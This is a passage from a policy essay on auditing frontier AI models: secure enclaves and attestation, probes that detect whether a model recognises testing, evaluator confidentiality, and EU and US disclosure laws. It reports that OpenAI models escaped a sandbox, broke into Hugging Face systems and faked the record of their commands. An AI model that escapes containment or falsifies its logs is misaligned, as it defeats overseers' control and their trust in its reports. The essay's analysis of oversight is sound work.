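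2. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory.
3. As each layer of software loads, the system computes its *hash*, a short number that changes if anybody alters the software. The chip signs a report of the hashes, called a *hardware attestation*.
4. The developer and the evaluator each compare these hashes with the ones they expect. If they match, the developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in her questions, both over encrypted connections.
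5. The enclave runs the test, releases the results that both sides agreed on, and shuts down.

A hash is useful only to someone who knows which software it belongs to. Ideally the software is public, and anyone can rebuild it and get the same hash. This is a problem if the developer wants to hide part of the code that runs its model. Trask and colleagues propose restricting the hidden part to approved operations, such as adding two lists of numbers, that can't send anything out of the enclave.

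Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that it won't conspire with whoever runs the machine. People with physical access to the hardware are also a danger. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats guards and inspections as a prerequisite, rather than relying on signing keys or tamper-evident seals alone.

### Looking inside without taking the weights

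An enclave that returns just a model's answers protects secrets but gives the evaluator only black-box access. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, proposes adding a standard interface through which an evaluator can request information about the model's internal computations without receiving the raw weights. It also proposes a controlled exit that limits what can leave the enclave.

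Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed a similar system. According to *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), it lets an evaluator copy activations, change them to see how the model's behaviour changes, calculate gradients for an input, and see which parts of the model handle each token.

An evaluator might want to know whether a model recognises that she is testing it. The developer loads the weights into a secure enclave. She sends in 1,000 test conversations and 1,000 ordinary ones, and requests the activations from one layer. A program inside the enclave trains a probe on them. The enclave then releases the probe's accuracy and perhaps a few examples, while the weights and the full activations stay inside.

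Limiting how much data can leave protects the weights very well from theft. The files for Kimi K3 take up 1.4 terabytes, so if each audit could release at most one gigabyte, a thief would need 1,400 audits to copy them all. But a size limit does little to protect small secrets. The length of a single list of activations may reveal the model's width, and a clever training trick might fit in one sentence. Audits therefore need limits on the kind of information that leaves as well as the amount. They could often release summaries, such as the 256-number summaries from which Goyal and colleagues detected familiar kinds of lies.

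The ICML paper describes three ways to set up such a system, each dividing trust differently between the parties, so that more developers may accept at least one. According to the paper, the enclaves are ready for use. The interface is only a design, which somebody still has to build and test.

### What the pilots have shown

Three trials give some idea of how close this is to working:

| Trial | Model | Scale | What was secret |
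|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, 2024 | GPT-2 | five rows of a biology dataset | nothing |
| Pour Demain, 2026 | Zhipu's GLM-5.1, about 744 billion parameters | eight Nvidia H200 chips | nothing, since it is an open model |
| Google DeepMind with outside evaluators, August 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | one Nvidia H100 chip | the weights and the test prompts |

The 2024 trial was a rehearsal. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), running the test took under two hours, and each side could approve or refuse the computations.

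Pour Demain showed that an evaluator can read a very large model's activations inside an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil supplied the platform, report that the enclave slowed the work by 33 to 38%, compared with 5 to 7% in ordinary use. Copying activations forces the main processor to send instructions to the graphics chips one at a time, and the enclave has to encrypt all of this traffic. An evaluator could easily tolerate the enclave's slowdown. In one measurement, sending instructions one at a time made the model about three and a half times slower even without encryption.

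Google's pilot was the first to protect real secrets on both sides. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators couldn't see Gemini's weights and Google couldn't see the evaluators' prompts. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as chemical weapons and self-harm, and Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own.

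Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, are commendably frank in their technical report about the gaps in this protection. Some of Google's code remained hidden, and making all of it checkable would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the exact system software, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Google also owned the model and ran the cloud, so the evaluators still had to trust Google not to look at their prompts. Running the enclave on another company's cloud would help, and would also show how much Google trusts the technology with its own weights.

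Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is a small model, and Trask and colleagues say the largest models will need enclaves spread across many machines. They found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

No trial has yet given evaluators deep access to a secret model. Pour Demain read the activations of a model that anyone can download, while Google's evaluators sent prompts to a secret model and read its answers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use. An obvious next step would be for a company to let an outsider run one agreed probe on a closed model.

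### Is it the same model?

A company might also show evaluators a different model from the one it uses. This could happen by accident, since companies keep many versions of a model and somebody could connect the wrong one.

An evaluator can roughly check whether the model she was given matches the public one by opening an ordinary customer account under another name and sending the same prompts to both, with randomness switched off if the company allows it. If the models would answer 5% of her prompts differently, 100 prompts will reveal a difference with probability 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 99%. Small differences between machines can also change an answer, so she would need to look into any mismatch. This check doesn't work for models that only employees use.

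Attestation can provide much stronger evidence. If the enclave's report includes a hash of the weights, the evaluator can prove which file she tested. Attestation could also stop a company from secretly answering her query with the model's response to a different input, which Goyal and colleagues' probes did not reliably detect.

The hash identifies a file, but it doesn't show that the company uses the same file anywhere else, so McCann-Sayles and Verma go too far in saying that auditors therefore know they are testing the correct weights. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes putting the enclave's signed results in a public registry, where users can check whether the system they are talking to has passed the audit. This requires the company to serve its customers from machines that can attest to what they are running. Any change to the weights produces a new hash, so a company that updates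 its model every week would need to repeat the tests every week or tell users that the audit covers an older version.

The attestation should also cover the system prompt and the classifiers. Even then it can't reveal a second model that the company never mentioned.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes special hardware that could also prove a developer ran certain tests at regular intervals during training, which would make the developer's own tests much more trustworthy. But MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that such hardware has long lead times, so evaluators will probably have to rely on records and site visits for some years.

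### What people remember

Enclaves and screened notes protect files, but an evaluator who reads that a promising training method failed at large scale can still remember it. Charnock and colleagues also worry about unwritten knowledge, such as how a company's engineers improve the performance of their agents. Evaluators might overhear this at lunch, and employees may tell them more in casual conversation than in a formal interview.

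A company could seat evaluators away from unrelated teams, but it can't keep them away from the engineers whose work they are assessing. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* suggests replacing the human evaluator with an open AI model running inside an enclave, where everyone can verify what software is running. If the enclave keeps no record, the auditor retains nothing after it shuts down. This might suit routine checks that both sides can specify in advance. It is much less suitable for an investigation like the one at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, where METR's AI agents were often unreliable and people had to keep asking new questions.

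Cooling-off periods are probably the best protection against evaluators using remembered secrets in a new job, because knowledge about frontier models goes out of date quickly. A year after leaving, an evaluator may know little that a competitor hasn't worked out for itself. The rule would have to restrict work for competitors of the developer evaluated, whereas the American rule for senior bank examiners covers only the banks they supervised. It would also make the job less attractive in a field that already has too few people, so somebody might have to pay evaluators while they wait.

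Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators under strong enough restrictions could be less of a risk than the company's own employees, who may be free to join a rival. This is a good answer to companies that worry about giving six evaluators access, since thousands of their employees know more.

Unlike an employee, who usually knows one company's current secrets, METR has seen private information from four competitors. An evaluator could accidentally reveal a method she saw at one company by asking another whether it has tried it. METR could assign different people to each company, but someone would still have to see the evidence from all four to compare them.

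## What governments receive and can demand

METR could compare four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report* only because all four agreed to take part. A government can legally require companies to hand over the same kind of records and fine those that refuse. So far, the American federal government and the British government have mostly asked companies to volunteer, while the European Union and three American states have passed laws.

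### Why a government might see more than the public

The most obvious reason is legal force. When a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the evidence missing from METR's November assessment, Anthropic said no. A regulator that could impose large fines would have been harder to refuse.

Officials also have strong reasons to keep companies' secrets. An American federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without authorisation can lose her job and go to prison for up to a year, whereas an evaluator who breaks a confidentiality agreement usually risks only a lawsuit.

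Answering some questions also requires a security clearance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, says that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". Checking whether a model's description of a warhead is right may be beyond a university physicist, and a government physicist who can do it isn't allowed to explain the result.

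But governments get hacked too. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. An office that held unredacted reports from every leading developer would be an even more tempting target than METR. That is a good reason to send officials reports and test results instead of copies of the weights, and to have them test models on the developer's servers.

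Companies may also capture the people who are supposed to regulate them. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement in 2025, but it was dropped after months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence", according to *Show Your Work* (2026), a report by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

A government could use its access to reward friends and punish critics. The Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in 2026, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is unpopular with the president's supporters. This doesn't show that the controls were political, but Londoño (2026) points out in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that outsiders can't tell whether politics played a part when they can't see how officials reach their decisions.

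Governments also want to use these models themselves. CAISI, the American government's testing institute, works with a taskforce called TRAINS, which lets evaluators from across the government take part in its tests. When the government set up TRAINS in 2024, its members included the National Security Agency, which hacks into foreign computers. OpenAI lists "sharing the state of frontier technology with the government" among the benefits of working with CAISI and its British counterpart. An agency that discovers that a model is good at hacking may warn the public, or it may keep the discovery secret and use the model for hacking.

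Most of these problems concern what officials do with information once they have it. A law can limit what they may use it for, make them report to the legislature, and require that copies go to more than one body so that no single office can suppress a bad result.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives officials the strongest powers of any law now in force. A company must keep technical documentation ready for the Commission's AI Office and national authorities. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the Act's threshold for "systemic risk", which the Act presumes at 10<sup>25</sup> training operations. American laws start at 10<sup>26</sup>, which most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 didn't reach.

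Companies with such models must test them, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. If the AI Office doubts what a company has told it, it can go further in three steps:

1. It can request documents and information by a deadline.
2. If these aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The company has to provide access through an interface or other technical means, which can include source code.
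3. It can require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Act let the Commission start enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

A few months earlier, the Commission had to negotiate for access. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview in April, and the Commission confirmed only on 1 June that it had reached an agreement, according to PPC Land (2026). The Commission's new powers should make access easier to get next time, provided the law covers the model.

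That isn't certain, because the Act's duties apply to models that companies place on the EU market. OpenAI's framework covers models the company has deployed externally and, "in some cases", models it uses internally, where the risk comes from a model evading oversight. The models that broke into Hugging Face were internal models being tested. The EU's Code of Practice asks companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, but it is unclear whether this would apply to a model that no customer has used.

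Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter also promise to send the AI Office a report on each model's risks by the time they release the model, and to give qualified independent evaluators "appropriate access" to test it. They can skip the outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and can't find anyone qualified. The second exception may apply often, because few organisations can do this work.

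The AI Office could settle what counts as appropriate by announcing which of Charnock and colleagues' three proposed levels it expects for which models. It could also hold non-signatories to the same standard, because the Act applies to them too. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

### California's SB 53

California's law took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a nonpublic summary of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses.

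OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both this legal duty to publish thresholds and part of the European Code. It sorts dangerous abilities into tiers and describes each tier in words. OpenAI compares pre-release test scores with levels it has "pre-determined", but the framework doesn't give those levels, and the final decision reflects "a holistic judgment". METR got much the same answer when it asked about gpt-oss in 2025.

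The framework contains some commitments that people could hold OpenAI to. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, and says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. An evaluator with access to the test records could check whether OpenAI did so for a particular model.

SB 53 doesn't require anyone to audit or otherwise check what companies report, and it gives no official the right to test their models. The Office of Emergency Services therefore has to trust a company's summary of its internal risks. California's Attorney General can sue a company for up to $1 million per violation.

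### Why the Hugging Face break-in wasn't reportable

Under SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law counts four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage;
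- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox and broke into another company's live systems. Most people would call that a loss of control, but the first three categories don't apply because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth comes closer to applying, because the agents had learned to fake the record of their commands. OpenAI was testing their hacking rather than their honesty, so the exception for tests may not help it. OpenAI could still argue that the deception didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

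OpenAI would also be the first to judge that argument. Its framework describes an internal process for deciding whether an incident meets the reporting criteria, and nobody outside the company takes part. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public might never hear about an incident even if a company reported it.

The injury requirement makes some sense as a way to spare the state reports of trivial events, but much less sense in a law meant to give early warning, because the most useful report describes a loss of control that hurt no one.

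### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Otherwise it is very similar to California's law.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, made Illinois the first state to require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits start in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Companies will publish redacted versions of the audit reports. They will also report incidents within 72 hours to the state's Attorney General and emergency management agency, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and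 $3 million for later ones.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions in the other two laws. An incident like the one at Hugging Face may therefore fall outside all three.

In the Illinois audit, an auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework. Suppose the company promised in its framework to test every model for help with biological weapons before release. The auditor could establish that the company skipped the test, which would be very useful to know, but a company that ran a poor test would still pass. A company could also make its audits easier to pass by promising less, but the framework is public, so critics would at least see the weaker promise.

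### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would address several of these problems. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It is listed as H.R. 9925, pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*). In August Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models, prompted by the Hugging Face break-in (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

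The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and give developers more duties as they grow. Both figures in the table cover the previous 36 months:

| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | any | any | public report on each new model; incident reports |
| Large | over $50 million | at least $1 billion | public framework; yearly compliance audit; quarterly summaries of internal risk |
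| Very large | over $5 billion | at least $10 billion | continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops the condition that someone must be hurt. Any loss of control of a frontier model or theft of its weights would count as a critical safety incident, which the developer would have to report to the Under Secretary within 72 hours. The break-in at Hugging Face would very likely qualify, though the bill doesn't define loss of control.

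The yearly audit resembles the one in Illinois. The auditor gets access to records, staff and systems, but the developer may require her to read sensitive material on its premises without taking copies. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

The licensed verifiers would have the harder job of judging whether a company's precautions are good enough, including for models that only its employees use. At least every six months, they would send a report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time. That is a big improvement on the contracts evaluators have signed so far, because the company couldn't remove anything before the government read it. A verifier would have to describe any material limits on its access. It could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the company had ignored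 its advice about the problem. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict, which evaluators who hope for repeat business usually lack.

Verifiers would judge a company's precautions adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. That standard is vague. Two honest verifiers could disagree completely about the same evidence, because nobody knows how to weigh a new cancer drug against a small chance of a pandemic.

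The bill is also inconsistent about redactions. Under one clause, officials receive the redacted version of the yearly audit, while another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary the full text. Congress could fix this with one sentence, but the computing threshold is a more serious problem. The Under Secretary may raise it but not lower it, so as developers learn to train powerful models with less computation, more of those models could fall outside the law.

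According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary would have to justify the order if the company challenged it. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds. This would give companies some protection against political use of the power, but an administration that wanted to punish a developer might still impose export controls.

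The bill would override the main provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws, replacing three weak systems of checking with one that would be much stronger if the federal government made it work. That depends heavily on the Under Secretary, who would be appointed by the Commerce Secretary and would license the verifiers. State attorneys general could sue under the federal law, but a court would pause a state's case if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations. An Attorney General friendly to the company could stall a strong state case by filing a weak federal one. Letting states keep their own incident reporting and audit requirements would be a sensible safeguard, though companies would have to do some of the paperwork twice.

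### Testing by agreement

Without a federal law, American officials test the models that companies choose to give them. OpenAI was one of the first to sign voluntary agreements with CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that these agreements cover tests before and after release, and that developers may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.

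Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand access to a company's models, so it relies on what companies choose to give. In 2025 OpenAI gave it helpful-only models and the reasoning of OpenAI's monitors, which is more than most evaluators get. OpenAI did so because it wanted the institute's help. A company that expected an unwelcome result could offer less.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework under which companies can submit their most powerful models to the government up to 30 days before release. PPC Land says the framework closely resembles a mandatory Biden-era requirement that Trump revoked on his first day back in office. The order also provides for classified tests, according to *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced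 Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives cyber and national security as reasons and promises to work with innovators, "not stifle them".

### The secret framework

Officials finished the framework by 1 August and presented it to the leading companies three days later. The companies agreed to it, but the administration decided not to publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that the public wouldn't learn which models the framework covers or what its thresholds are. The names of the "trusted partners" who may get early access to the models are secret too.

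The White House wouldn't comment to Semafor on its publication plans, so its supporters have to make much of the case for secrecy. Foreign governments could learn from the tests what American officials can and can't detect. Developers who knew the questions could train their models to pass. A company might also design a model to fall just below a public threshold.

These are good reasons to keep the test questions secret but poor reasons to hide the rules. Londoño, who works at the libertarian Cato Institute, accepts that some details should stay classified. But the companies with the most to gain from gaming a threshold have already seen the framework, so keeping it from others does little to stop them. Smaller developers who weren't briefed have to decide whether to join a scheme whose rules they can't read.

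Londoño argues mainly that testing is meant to give people a trustworthy second opinion on a company's claims. If nobody knows who tested a model, against what criteria or with what result, the public has to trust the White House as well as the company. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) made a similar appeal to the president in September and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models.

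Londoño goes too far in calling a framework like this worse than none. CAISI found a way to take over the computer that ChatGPT Agent was using, and OpenAI fixed it within a day. Customers would have been safer even if neither had mentioned it. Still, secret testing can improve a model without giving anyone outside the process a reason to trust the model.

The EU already takes a more sensible approach. Anyone can read the AI Act and the Code of Practice, but the AI Office keeps each company's answers confidential. The White House could likewise publish its definitions, its criteria and the list of trusted partners without revealing any test questions.

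### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a name that reflects the president's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control it calls for:

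1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

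The third layer is a real commitment to outside scrutiny, but the auditor reports its findings to the company's own board. The accord, as Mascellino describes it, promises nothing to the public or even to the government that arranged it. Trump called it "morally binding", but it carries no penalties, although it mentions that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", which seems more accurate than the claim by the president's adviser David Sacks that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

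### The regimes compared

| Regime | What the company discloses | Recipient | Who can check | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | documentation, risk report on each model, serious incidents | mainly the AI Office | the AI Office, by demanding access to the model; outside evaluators under the Code | enforceable since August |
| California SB 53 | framework and model reports | the public | nobody has a right to test or audit; the Attorney General can sue | in force |
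| | internal-risk summaries, incidents | Office of Emergency Services | as above | in force |
| New York RAISE Act | much the same as California | the public and the state | no audit | from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | much the same, plus a redacted audit report | the public and the state | a yearly auditor, from 2028 | from January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | much the same, plus verifiers' full reports | Commerce Department; redacted audits for the public | auditors and licensed verifiers, with access to staff and systems | a bill in the House |
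| CAISI and UK institute agreements | models, sometimes without safeguards | the two institutes | the institutes, using what the company provides | voluntary |
| White House testing framework | models, up to 30 days before release | the federal government and unnamed partners | unpublished | voluntary |
| White House Accord | auditors' findings | a committee of the company's board | an outside auditor | voluntary |

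Of these governments, only the EU can now test a frontier model over the developer's objection, and its power is weakest for models a company hasn't released. Most of the leading developers work on their unreleased models in California. The state receives a summary every three months, but SB 53 gives it no right to see the model the summary describes.
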